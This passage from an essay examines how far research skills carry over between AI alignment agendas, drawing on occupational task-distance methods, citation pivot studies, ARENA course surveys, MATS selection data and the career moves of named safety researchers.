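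distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The dot product a · b multiplies the two numbers for each task and adds the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Distance is 0 when two occupations use all tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no task in common. The mean distance was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Paper and pulp processing was 0.002 from printing, while banking and unskilled construction work were the farthest apart.

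Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records for more than 100,000 workers in West Germany from 1975 to 2001, and analysed only the men. Workers moved to much closer occupations than they would have by choosing at random in proportion to each occupation's size. Their moves also got shorter as their careers went on, especially among university graduates, whose moves shortened by 0.16 over ten years of work.

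Pay followed the same pattern. For graduates, the correlation between old and new wages was 0.35 for the closest moves, 0.31 for a typical move and nearly zero for the most distant. Workers who lost their jobs and found a similar occupation took a 12% pay cut, while those who had to move to a very distant one lost almost three times as much. In the published version, task-specific skill accounts for up to 52% of overall wage growth.

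Lost skill may not explain all of the difference in pay cuts. Workers choose their moves, as Gathmann and Schönberg acknowledge, and someone who goes from banking to a building site after a layoff may have done so because no bank would hire them. They might have taken a large pay cut in a similar job too.

### Ten invented hours

The same calculation works for alignment research, but nobody has surveyed researchers about their tasks, so the hours below are invented. They show how a researcher might split ten hours of work in each agenda.

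| Agenda | Experiment code | Training | Activation analysis | Prompts and graders | Human studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Model organisms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Scalable oversight | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

For interpretability and evaluations, the dot product is 4×4 + 1×0 + 4×0 + 1×5 + 0×1 = 21. The lengths are √34 and √42, so the distance is

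1 − 21/√(34 × 42) = 0.44.

Model organisms research is a distance of 0.22 from interpretability and 0.27 from evaluations, so it is about halfway between them. Oversight is only 0.07 from evaluations but 0.37 from interpretability. In the simplest form of their model, Gathmann and Schönberg assume that a worker who changes jobs keeps a share of task skill equal to one minus the distance between the two jobs. An evaluator would then keep 93% of their task skill on a move to oversight and 56% on a move to interpretability.

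Comparing 0.44 with the German mean of 0.24 would not show that the move is long, because the German vectors record how many workers do each of nineteen tasks, while the vectors here record invented hours on five tasks.

The choice of categories matters even more. An interpretability researcher might spend one of the four coding hours on sampling replies and three on code that reads or changes activations, while an evaluator spends all four on sampling. Counting sampling and activation code as separate tasks raises the distance from 0.44 to 0.74. Keeping all code in one category, but merging "activation analysis" with "prompts and graders" into "measuring what a model does", lowers the distance from 0.44 to 0.02, even though both people spend their hours as before. This is the same difficulty Thorndike and Woodworth faced, because the answer depends on what counts as one element.

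Gathmann and Schönberg repeated their analysis with three broad groups of tasks instead of nineteen and got similar results, so the problem is less serious for them. They compare many pairs of occupations, and a banker is farther from a builder than from an accountant on almost any list of tasks. In alignment, too, the order of the distances is more reliable than their size. Interpretability is farther from evaluations than model organisms research is with both the original and the split categories, but even this order does not hold with the merged ones.

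The formula also leaves out several things that affect how hard a move is. It gives the same distance in both directions, even if one direction is harder. It treats all tasks as equally different, so prompting a grader is as far from prompting a debater as it is from calculating a gradient. And it counts hours regardless of how well they were used, so a researcher who patches activations with the wrong baseline has the same vector as one who works the same hours with the right baseline.

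### When scientists change direction

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same formula to scientists. They counted how often each paper cited each journal, did the same for the author's earlier papers, and defined the size of the pivot as one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts. The study covered more than 25 million papers over 45 years, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025).

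The farther researchers moved from their earlier work, the fewer citations they received. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field, and researchers who turned to Covid-19 faced it too, despite the intense interest in that subject.

Lost skill is one explanation for the penalty, but there are at least two others. The first is selection. Scientists may change direction because their old work is going badly, or may put less effort into a side project than into their main research, and in either case the new paper would have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues address this by looking at scientists who had an outside reason to move, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on. They still found a penalty, which makes selection less likely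 to be the whole explanation. But a retraction may also damage the reputation or plans of those who relied on the paper.

The other explanation is that a newcomer lacks an audience. Citations measure whether people read and use a paper, and a newcomer doesn't have the colleagues who would hear about it first. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version raised further possibilities, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned using journals rather than fields to measure distance.

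Looking at doctoral admissions helps to separate reputation from skill, because applicants have little of either. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing discipline already faced a penalty. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced it by roughly three quarters, though the evidence is only suggestive. A letter doesn't change an applicant's skills, so much of the penalty probably reflects the doubts of admissions committees, but students with such a letter may also have had more contact with the new field. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, which suggests that some of the doubts were justified.

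*Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict this. It compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and found that those who changed direction most also gained most in citations per paper. Part of the gain may be a statistical effect, since people with weak early results have more reason to leave and more room to improve. The comparison also leaves out the worst outcomes, because scientists who moved and then stopped publishing have no later papers. But this gain and the penalty found by Hill and colleagues could both be real. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with what its author did before, so the penalty is largest just after a move, and a scientist who has settled in a new field no longer counts as pivoting.

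### A near move with a far part

By the journal measure, a move between alignment agendas would be a very small pivot, because interpretability and evaluations papers cite many of the same conferences. A move from chemistry to sociology would be far larger. The size of the penalty Hill and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to what an evaluator who takes up interpretability would face. The audience effect should also be weaker, since the agendas share many readers and employers.

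The task measure separates the agendas better, placing evaluations and oversight close together and interpretability farther away. This agrees with the table of shared steps, which lists almost no steps unique to evaluations. The move also counts as near transfer on most of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, including setting, tools and purpose.

Singley and Anderson's study of text editors probably offers the best comparison. Moving between evaluations and oversight looks like moving from ED to EDT, where two days of practice on one editor helped nearly as much as two days on the other. Moving from either branch to interpretability looks more like switching to Emacs, where earlier practice on other editors gave people about 60% of the planning gains they would have got from practicing on Emacs itself. These figures come from secretarial students who used text editors for a week, so they give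 only a rough idea of what to expect in research careers. Still, they make it unlikely that an experienced evaluator would start interpretability from nothing, or could move into it without learning new skills.

The remaining difficulty should also appear late, when the code already runs and the newcomer has to interpret an odd result. Timing only how long a newcomer takes to get a first notebook working would therefore miss the hard part and make the agendas look closer than they are.

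## What do courses and selection tests treat as common?

Anyone who designs a course or entrance test for alignment researchers has to decide what all of them need to know, whichever agenda they end up working on. These decisions are the considered guesses of people who have taught or supervised many newcomers, though they don't measure how far skills carry over between agendas.

### What ARENA teaches first

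The best-known technical course is ARENA (2026), the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. The two cohorts that finished in the first half of 2026 both started with an optional week on the fundamentals of neural networks, then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a last week on a project. Interpretability has the most material, with 12 sets of exercises compared with five each for reinforcement learning and evaluations, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

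Early in 2026 ARENA added eight sets, each one or two days long. Three are on interpretability and cover probes, graphs of how a model's internal features influence each other, and models trained to answer questions about activations. The other five form a new chapter, Alignment Science. In one, learners work with models that show emergent misalignment. In another, they build an investigator agent, a model that questions a second model over a long conversation to draw out bad behaviour.

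ARENA recommends one earlier unit before all eight. In it, learners build a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch. They write the code that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens, then train the network to predict the next token. The only other dependency is an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, which helps with some of the eight.

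So the branches share a short set of prerequisites, and none of them requires another. Someone can study investigator agents without ever having trained a probe. This fits the idea of a shared core, but the core it implies is small and isn't specific to alignment. If the fundamentals take five days, the transformer material one and a new unit two, a complete beginner needs eight days to finish the unit. Someone who has already done a different unit needs two, which is 75% less. But a machine-learning engineer who once built a transformer and has never read a safety paper also needs two, so the whole saving comes from general machine-learning knowledge.

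A list of prerequisites also leaves out material that is useful but not required. ARENA's unit on emergent misalignment teaches learners to write autoraters, load LoRA models and run steering experiments, and all three come up again later in the chapter. ARENA put that unit first for its own cohorts but doesn't require it. Its designers seem to think one unit makes the next somewhat easier, but they don't estimate how much.

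The same unit combines methods from different agendas. Learners take model organisms that someone else built, grade their replies as an evaluator would, and steer them as an interpretability researcher would. In one exercise, they have to work out why a given steering experiment failed. This is one of the few exercises in any course that practise the judgement newcomers to an agenda mostly lack.

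Two of the four agendas are thin or missing in ARENA's curriculum. Learners study model organisms that other people trained, but the 2026 release had no exercises on training their own. Scalable oversight isn't a weekly subject, though it was one of the most frequent requests from the cohort of May and June 2026, and some participants also asked for debate and model organisms. The curriculum is therefore better evidence about what interpretability and evaluations have in common than about what all four agendas share.

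Other courses can't add much independent support, because they borrow from ARENA and would repeat any mistake its designers made about what belongs in the shared core. TARA (2026), a 14-week programme for people in Asian and Pacific cities who study while working, uses ARENA's curriculum. BlueDot Impact's course, *ARENA*, keeps the fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning and the project, but has no unit on evaluations.

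### What 26 participants said they had learned

ARENA 8.0, which ran in May and June 2026, had 571 applicants and 26 participants who finished. ARENA asked those 26 to rate their own skill out of ten before the first day and again on the last, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. The last column below gives the gains that ARENA measured the same way with 29 people in January and February.

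| Subject | Before | After | Gain | Weeks to learn alone | Gain, previous cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 (all fundamentals) | 2.5 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

(ARENA gives the final interpretability score as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another.)

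The last row is consistent with transfer but doesn't establish it. Evaluations came last, showed the largest gain and would have taken the least time to learn alone, as one would expect if the earlier weeks had already taught most of it. But ARENA asked for these skill ratings only at the start and the end, so the 3.6-point gain combines anything interpretability contributed with what the evaluations week taught directly. There was also no comparison group, and five weeks among safety researchers might have raised the scores even of people who skipped the exercises.

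The simpler explanation is that the exercises on evaluations are easier. Participants felt they could have learned much of that week's material on their own, and only one of the 26 named it as their favourite. They also complained that they couldn't easily tell from the exercises whether their work was on track. Some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. So they found the code easy but were unsure whether their results meant anything. Interpreting results is where the difficulty should lie if most of the daily steps in evaluations work are shared with other branches.

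Self-ratings may also be hard to compare. The second cohort had more doctoral students than the first and was chosen from a much larger pool of applicants, yet it initially rated itself lower in PyTorch (4.3 against 4.9) and in evaluations (3.7 against 4.5). ARENA doesn't think the intake was weaker, but suspects that academics from outside the field were more aware of what they didn't know. If so, a 4 from a particle physicist and a 4 from a software engineer represent different amounts of skill. One person's scale may also shift, because someone who has spent a week on interpretability knows better how much there is to learn. Afterwards, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underrated themselves.

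Self-ratings on narrow questions are a little more trustworthy, because people have a clearer idea of whether they can build a given thing than of how to rate their skill at interpretability. Confidence in building a small one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1. These ratings are still opinions, and each concerns a task that the course had just taught.

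### A course that could measure transfer

ARENA could test how far skills carry over between branches by changing its timetable. It could randomly assign participants to three groups, with one spending a week on interpretability, another on reinforcement learning and the third on evaluations. On the Monday of the second week, everyone would get the same unfamiliar evaluation task, such as finding out whether a fine-tuned model is more sycophantic than its base model. The organisers would plant a fault in the materials, such as a grader that misses a fifth of the bad replies. Assessors who don't know the group assignments would record how many hours each person takes to reach a sound answer.

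The formula from the text-editor experiments then applies almost unchanged:

transfer = (T_RL − T_interp) / (T_RL − T_eval) × 100%,

where each T is a group's average time. If the reinforcement-learning group takes ten hours, the interpretability group eight and the evaluations group five, transfer is 2/5, or 40%. The reinforcement-learning group matters most to this design. Its members have had just as much practice with PyTorch, the same teachers and an equally hard week, so whatever advantage the interpretability group has over them can't come from general practice at machine learning. A comparison with people who had spent the week at home would show a larger effect and tell us less.

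Without the planted fault, the test would mostly measure how quickly people get code to run. A second version that ends with an interpretability task would show whether the move is harder in the other direction.

Such a study needs more people than one course has. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups 80% of the time, each group needs about

2 × (2.8/0.5)² ≈ 63 people,

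or 189 in all, which is more than seven cohorts the size of ARENA 8.0. A test beforehand would help. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them would cut the number to about 32 per group, or four cohorts. ARENA ran twice in the first half of 2026 and again that autumn, so this is feasible within a couple of years. It would be a harder sell to the participants, a third of whom would get an extra week of their least favourite subject.

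### Choosing people before choosing their agenda

Fellowships have more at stake in how they select people than courses do, because they pay people for months of research. MATS gives all applicants to its Empirical track the same first tests, whichever agenda they prefer. MATS says these applicants must be able to plan experiments on language models or other deep-learning systems, carry them out, and use each result to improve the next one quickly. They need solid Python skills "with and without AI coding tools", enough infrastructure skill to run models at moderate scale, and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Education and seniority count for less than in the other tracks. Some streams have additional criteria, such as a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems for one that builds theories of deep learning.

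For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS gave all applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical track applicants who passed the first stage then took one or two standardised tests, of research taste and technical implementation. They applied to particular streams only after passing these. Each stream's mentors then ranked applicants, often after holding their own interviews and work tests. Applicants who wanted to work on interpretability therefore took the same tests as those who wanted to work on oversight until quite late in the process.

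An applicant from the previous round describes the tests in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026). The coding test was mostly about writing good evaluations of language model output. The taste test described a fictional AI scenario and asked applicants for hypotheses and the order in which they would pursue them. Both tests closely match the common steps of an experiment, since researchers in every agenda have to grade outputs and choose the next run.

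This applicant had a background in mathematics and automated planning, with no machine learning on their résumé. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores people were posting online, but still got a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. The other eight streams they applied to rejected them. They had the impression that their essay for the OpenAI stream, a detailed research proposal, had won them the interview. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the common tests may set a minimum bar, and that streams may choose among the applicants who clear it using more specific criteria.

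Some fellows are accepted before they know which agenda they will work on. The stream run by Anthropic's mentors has a single application for several areas, including oversight, model organisms and model internals. Mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before each is assigned one. Anthropic's own fellowship, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, works in a similar way. Its areas include scalable oversight, model organisms and interpretability, and fellows choose among projects that mentors pitch. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), written for engineering students, lists strong Python as the main technical requirement. Anthropic's advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts lists experience in one of the research areas among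 the things that strong candidates "may also have". Anthropic's permanent alignment roles require much more engineering experience.

Both organisations assume that a good Python programmer with a mentor can learn what is specific to an agenda in a few months. Anthropic has run its programme on this assumption for several cohorts, and presumably would have stopped if most fellows had done badly. But the mentor picks a question worth asking and recognises when a result is too good to be true, so the fellow can do well without the judgement that takes longest to acquire. Neither organisation relies on skills transferring between agendas, since a physicist who has never touched a language model is as welcome as an evaluator.

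A late choice of project is not an experiment either, because fellows pick projects that suit them. Someone who enjoys linear algebra will probably pick model internals. A shared application is also cheaper to run, and would make sense even if the agendas had less in common.

### Do mentors in different agendas pick different people?

If the agendas require the same skills, their mentors should favour the same applicants. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) tests this on data from MATS's summer 2026 round. It is not clear who published the analysis, which is unsigned and sits on a separate site from MATS's own, and no MATS page is known to link to it. Its details fit what is public. Like MATS, it puts the cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and it calls the Anthropic mentors' stream the "Megastream", as MATS did that summer. It reads like a working paper by someone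 with access to the applications. Nothing shows that MATS checked or endorsed it, and outsiders can't inspect the data, so its results are suggestive at best.

About 2,200 people applied. A language model scored their materials, and the roughly 600 with the best overall scores in the Empirical track went on to apply to streams. The formula, given in *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, was the same for every empirical stream:

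score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills,

where the technical part was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mathematics thus made up 7% of the total.

The formula also contains a guess about how well skills transfer. It counted an applicant's research skills in full if their experience matched the streams they had applied to, at 85% if it was adjacent, and at 60% if it was distant. Nobody seems to have measured these discounts, but they are a rare attempt in the field to put a number on how much carries over.

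*A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* then examines which attributes were associated with being ranked by at least one stream. It groups the streams by hand into families and fits a separate logistic regression for each family, with the five attributes as predictors. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, so they show how strongly each attribute counted relative to the spread among applicants. Control, in the last column, is the study of safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them.

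| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |
| Research (adjusted for relevance) | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
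| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The coefficient for machine-learning engineering is nearly the same in all three families, as expected if they share a core, but the coefficient for mathematics varies. At the interpretability streams, the mathematics coefficient is 1.16, so each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds of being ranked by e^1.16, or 3.2. This would raise an applicant's chance from 6.8% to about 19%. At the evaluation streams, the same increase in mathematics would make hardly any difference.

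The table has no error bars, but one can work out roughly how small they could be. With n applicants, of whom a share p are ranked, the standard error of such a coefficient is at least about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

If applicants in the regression were ranked at the same rate as the others, the standard error is 0.22 for interpretability and 0.19 for control and oversight. The gap of 1.01 between their mathematics coefficients is then about three and a half standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The engineering coefficients are each within about one and a half standard errors of zero, so their agreement may be due to chance. The soft-skills gap between evaluations and oversight is also large, though the analysis suggests that the score may mean different things in different streams.

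The analysis's commentary describes the weight that control and oversight streams gave mathematics as strongly negative, but its table has +0.15, so one of them is wrong. The contrast with interpretability holds either way. The families are also rough, since one stream is in two of them, model organisms have no family of their own, and Nanda's interpretability stream is missing because he selects separately.

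A preference for mathematicians doesn't show that interpretability needs them, since many mentors may favour people with backgrounds like their own. But the result is consistent with the guide for newcomers that singled out linear algebra for people who want to study model internals, and with the task distances, by which interpretability is farther from evaluations than oversight is. It also suggests that if programmes use one common score, a gifted mathematician with a middling research record could be rejected before any interpretability mentor saw the application.

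Being chosen is not the same as doing well. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compares scores on a standard coding test with what happened later in three earlier cohorts. The scores predicted who got in, but their correlation with mentors' ratings of the fellows' work was about zero. Someone might conclude that coding, the most obvious part of the shared core, doesn't matter. That would be a mistake, for the reason that made coding stop telling fellows apart in the earlier example of a selective fellowship. Suppose the test correlates at 0.3 with research performance among all applicants, and that selection halves the spread of scores among those admitted. The correlation among fellows falls to

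0.3 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.5²) = 0.16.

The analysis relates applications to mentors' ratings for only 37 to 58 fellows per cohort. Even with 58, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.26, so a real effect of this size could easily be missed. Mentors scored fellows on four dimensions, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation, so it would also be hard to identify a fellow who coded well but reasoned badly.

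## What do the careers of fellows and lab researchers show?

Some people change research agenda during their careers, so their histories should contain evidence about how hard it is to move. These histories cover years, whereas a mentor's rating covers a few months of supervised work. The largest fellowships follow up their alumni, but mainly to find out whether the training led to work in AI safety.

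### How many stay in the field

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on safety. Applied to all of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025, the second figure would mean at least 70 new employees. The real number is probably lower, because the 35% presumably leaves out people still in the programme.

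The first cohort had higher figures. More than 80% of its members produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and over 40% joined the company. But Anthropic had planned for only 10 to 15 people. If the cohort had 12, "over 40%" means at least five, and the 95% interval for five out of 12 is about 19% to 68%. The later 35% falls within that range, so it is not evidence that later fellows did worse. The publication rate may have dropped partly because recent fellows are still writing.

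Anthropic's staff work with fellows for months before the company hires any, so the 35% suggests many newcomers learn an agenda well enough to impress people who know their work. However, a fellow who built model organisms and then took a job building more of them counts toward that figure just as much as one who switched to interpretability.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Only 72 people replied, or 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. If none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably nearer to 78% than to either extreme, but it may be lower than 78% because people who have left a field have less reason to fill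 in its surveys.

People described as "working on alignment" may also have something less secure than a job. MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, in which scholars continued their research after the main programme, reports that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But 33% of all the scholars were independent researchers, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found a job by December 2024. Most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Most of these percentages fit a group of 18, in which one person makes up nearly six percentage points.

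The results of a survey from the third quarter of 2025 are more impressive but doubtful. They appear in *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, another page of the unsigned analysis of MATS applications that MATS is not known to have endorsed. The analysis covers 106 of the survey's 123 respondents. Its figures for each cohort, added together, put about 95% of them at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. A lab could count as a safety organisation too, but 81% is hard to believe. Of the roughly 50 people Nanda has mentored, about seven work at frontier companies, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviews people about their careers. The analysis is also inconsistent. The share at safety organisations is "50–80%+" in its summary, lower than in its table. According to the summary, alumni credit MATS with connections and a stronger CV more than with skills, but the most common answer in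 the table is increased skill, with 32 mentions.

| Group | People counted | Published | Working on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cohort | 10–15 planned | Over 80% | Over 40% at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, all cohorts | More than 200 | Over 65% | Over 35% of past cohorts at Anthropic |
| MATS, to summer 2023 | 72 of about 157 | 68% | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Probably 18 | 75% | 61% full-time |
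| MATS, 2025 survey | 106 of 123 respondents | 64% | 95% (doubtful) |

The rows measure different things. Nearly half of the alumni in MATS's first survey had published a post on the forum LessWrong, which is easier than getting a paper into a conference. For 2026, MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 80% of alumni, out of more than 527 people trained, work in the field, but it doesn't state how many alumni MATS traced.

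### No record of who changed agenda

Testing whether skills transfer requires comparing each person's earlier and later research agendas, and these figures include neither. Anthropic and MATS could collect both by adding two survey questions. Outsiders can't infer them from job titles, because a "Member of Technical Staff" who moves from oversight to interpretability usually keeps the title.

The name of a fellow's stream is also a poor guide to what the fellow worked on. Four of the alumni on MATS's homepage trained with Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, between 2022 and 2023. Johannes Treutlein co-wrote a conceptual paper on models that make predictions. Marius Hobbhahn published work on mechanistic interpretability. Nina Panickssery developed a way to steer Llama 2, an open model, and the paper won an award at a leading conference on language processing. Jesse Hoogland, whose stream was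 called Deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training. If all four were recorded as starting in deception research, several would wrongly appear to have changed agenda.

Even accurate records would need a correction for the job market. Suppose 60 fellows trained in interpretability and 40 in evaluations, and three years later 30 of the 100 work in interpretability and 70 in evaluations. At least 30 interpretability fellows must have moved, however hard the move was. If training had no influence on where people ended up, the expected number would be

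60 × 70/100 = 42.

If a survey found that 35 interpretability fellows, or 58%, had moved to evaluations, that would be weak evidence that skills transfer easily, because 35 is closer to the 30 moves that the job market forced than to the 42 expected if training made no difference. Neither the count nor the percentage would measure how long people took to do good work in evaluations.

### From oversight to evaluations

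Individual histories fill part of this gap. Two of the best documented come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR is known for estimating the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Two of the people behind that measure worked on scalable oversight before moving to evaluations.

Beth Barnes evaluated oversight techniques at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Episode 34 of the podcast AXRP (2024) mentions that her earlier work included debate. At OpenAI she had also tested code-writing models for misalignment before their release, so she already knew part of an evaluator's job when, in 2022, she started the group that became METR. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Barnes says she made the change because the problem was important.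 She says people couldn't agree on what existing models could do, let alone future ones.

Barnes says the hard part at METR was deciding what to measure. Its researchers moved from tests built around a single skill that models supposedly lack to long, varied, realistic tasks. She thinks only a tiny part of the uncertainty is statistical noise. Nearly all of it is about how the results carry over to the real world, which researchers can't work out with standard statistical skills.

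David Rein told the same interviewer that thinking about scalable oversight "is what really got me started on evaluations". Scalable oversight was a major motivation for GPQA, his test of graduate-level questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Oversight researchers can use such questions to study judges who lack the knowledge to check an answer, and AI companies adopted the same questions to measure ability.

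At METR, Rein needed a different kind of measure, because models eventually reach the top of any fixed test. He had helped develop the task-length measure by January 2026, when episode 47 of AXRP (2026) introduced him as a specialist in agent evaluation. To build it, METR hired people with relevant experience and timed them on tasks lasting from seconds to about 15 hours, in nearly the same computer environment as the agents. It obtained times for roughly two-thirds of the tasks and estimated the rest. Many technical researchers are unsure how to run studies with people, and those who have worked on oversight are the most likely to have learned. This supports the short distance that the task comparison found between oversight and evaluations.

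Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, left DeepMind and started at the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls seeing the move as giving up technical safety research for policy advice, and now calls this view "a bad take". Much more safety research can happen outside AI companies than Irving had realised. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advising concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and the rest included statistics and elicitation for evaluations. By the end, 80% was broad work with most of the institute's research teams. As chief scientist, Irving had to advise on many agendas anyway, so this is weak evidence of how a junior researcher would cope with such a range.

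### From interpretability to evaluations

Hobbhahn moved from interpretability to mostly evaluations within months. He did his doctorate in Bayesian machine learning from 2020 to 2023, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. In the winter of 2022–23, while still a doctoral student, he joined Hubinger's MATS stream and wrote about interpretability. He ran Apollo Research from May 2023, according to his CV, and describes himself as working mostly on evaluations but still interested in interpretability. He credits MATS above all with introducing people who came to know and trust each other enough to found an organisation together.

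Apollo Research also continued to work on interpretability, and one early project had mostly negative results. One lesson Apollo drew was that it had tried to scale the project up to large models before it was sure enough about toy ones. Choosing the order of experiments is part of the shared core, so researchers who had the core skills in principle still made a serious mistake in applying them.

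Joseph Bloom is one of two alumni of Nanda's stream who lead research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. He had done independent interpretability research and maintained TransformerLens, a library for working with model activations. His team at the institute was first called White Box Evaluations, meaning tests with access to a model's internals, and he described it as primarily an interpretability team. He now runs the Model Transparency team, which he writes is "generally concerned with oversight", including monitoring and auditing.

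Bloom has gone from interpretability to evaluations to oversight, though some of this may be a change of label, since an auditor can use the same probes as an interpretability researcher. The habits he emphasises at the institute, such as recording predictions in advance and separating observations from conclusions, would be useful in any of the four agendas.

### Moves in other directions

Lawrence Chan has moved between interpretability and evaluations three times. He studied interpretability and adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (METR, *Lawrence Chan*). In January 2023 he began evaluating language models at METR, then called ARC Evals (MATS, *Lawrence Chan*). Later that year, in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* (Chan, 2023), he listed nine projects he would otherwise pursue, including ambitious interpretability. He left about six weeks later,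 worked on interpretability among other things, and returned to METR in August 2024.

Chan now thinks leaving METR was a mistake, though he says the decision made sense at the time. He found the interpretability projects interesting, and a workshop he organised was so full that fire rules kept people out. But he no longer thinks his ideas about interpretability were very good, and he believes he undervalued METR's resources and what he could do there.

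Chan's first regret is about research taste and the second is about his employer, so neither suggests that he lacked the technical skill for interpretability. This fits Nanda's warning that taste can translate poorly between fields, although Chan had worked on interpretability before he took up evaluations. Because of that earlier work, his return to interpretability doesn't show how long the move would take an evaluator with no such background.

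Eleni Angelou started in evaluations and led a project that tested language models on scientific tasks. Angelou more recently took up mechanistic interpretability and led a fellowship stream on its theory in the winter of 2025–26. People who enter the subject through theory may avoid some of the difficulty of learning to patch activations correctly.

Daniel Tan, by contrast, lost interest in basic interpretability methods. Tan lists poor mentorship, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste" among the problems, but considers motivation the biggest. The work felt too far from the conceptual questions Tan cared about, and Tan most enjoyed testing other people's interpretability results for faults. Tan also co-authored, with Betley and colleagues, the study in which training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned. Looking for such faults is good preparation for that kind of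 study because it requires asking what else could explain an effect.

Treutlein's background is in theory. After his conceptual work with Hubinger in 2022, he began a doctorate and wrote about scoring rules that reward honest predictions. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways safety measures could fail. He describes MATS as a "matchmaker" that got him involved in Hubinger's projects.

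Hoogland changed direction during his training. His interest in how models develop led him to help organise two conferences, which gave rise to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. He now directs Timaeus, which works on that agenda and on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning.

| Person | From | To | When | What carried over | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
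| Barnes | Oversight | Evaluations | 2022 | Testing models before release | Choosing tasks that predict real-world effects |
| Rein | Oversight | Evaluations | By January 2026 | Hard questions with known answers | Timing people on long tasks |
| Irving | Oversight | Safety cases, advice on evaluations | April 2024 | Technical judgement | Working inside government |
| Hobbhahn | Interpretability | Evaluations | May 2023 | Machine learning, colleagues from MATS | Running an organisation |
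| Bloom | Interpretability | Evaluations, then oversight | After MATS in 2023–24 | Tools for model internals | Monitoring and auditing |
| Chan | Interpretability | Evaluations | January 2023; again August 2024 | Machine-learning research | Testing large language models |
| Chan | Evaluations | Interpretability | Late 2023 | Earlier interpretability work | Ideas for an ambitious agenda |
| Angelou | Evaluations | Interpretability | By winter 2025–26 | Experience with language models | Model internals |
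| Tan | Interpretability | Model organisms | By 2025 | Looking for faults in methods | Training flawed models |
| Treutlein | Theory | Stress-testing | 2022 to 2024 | Thinking about incentives, his mentor | Work on a company's models |
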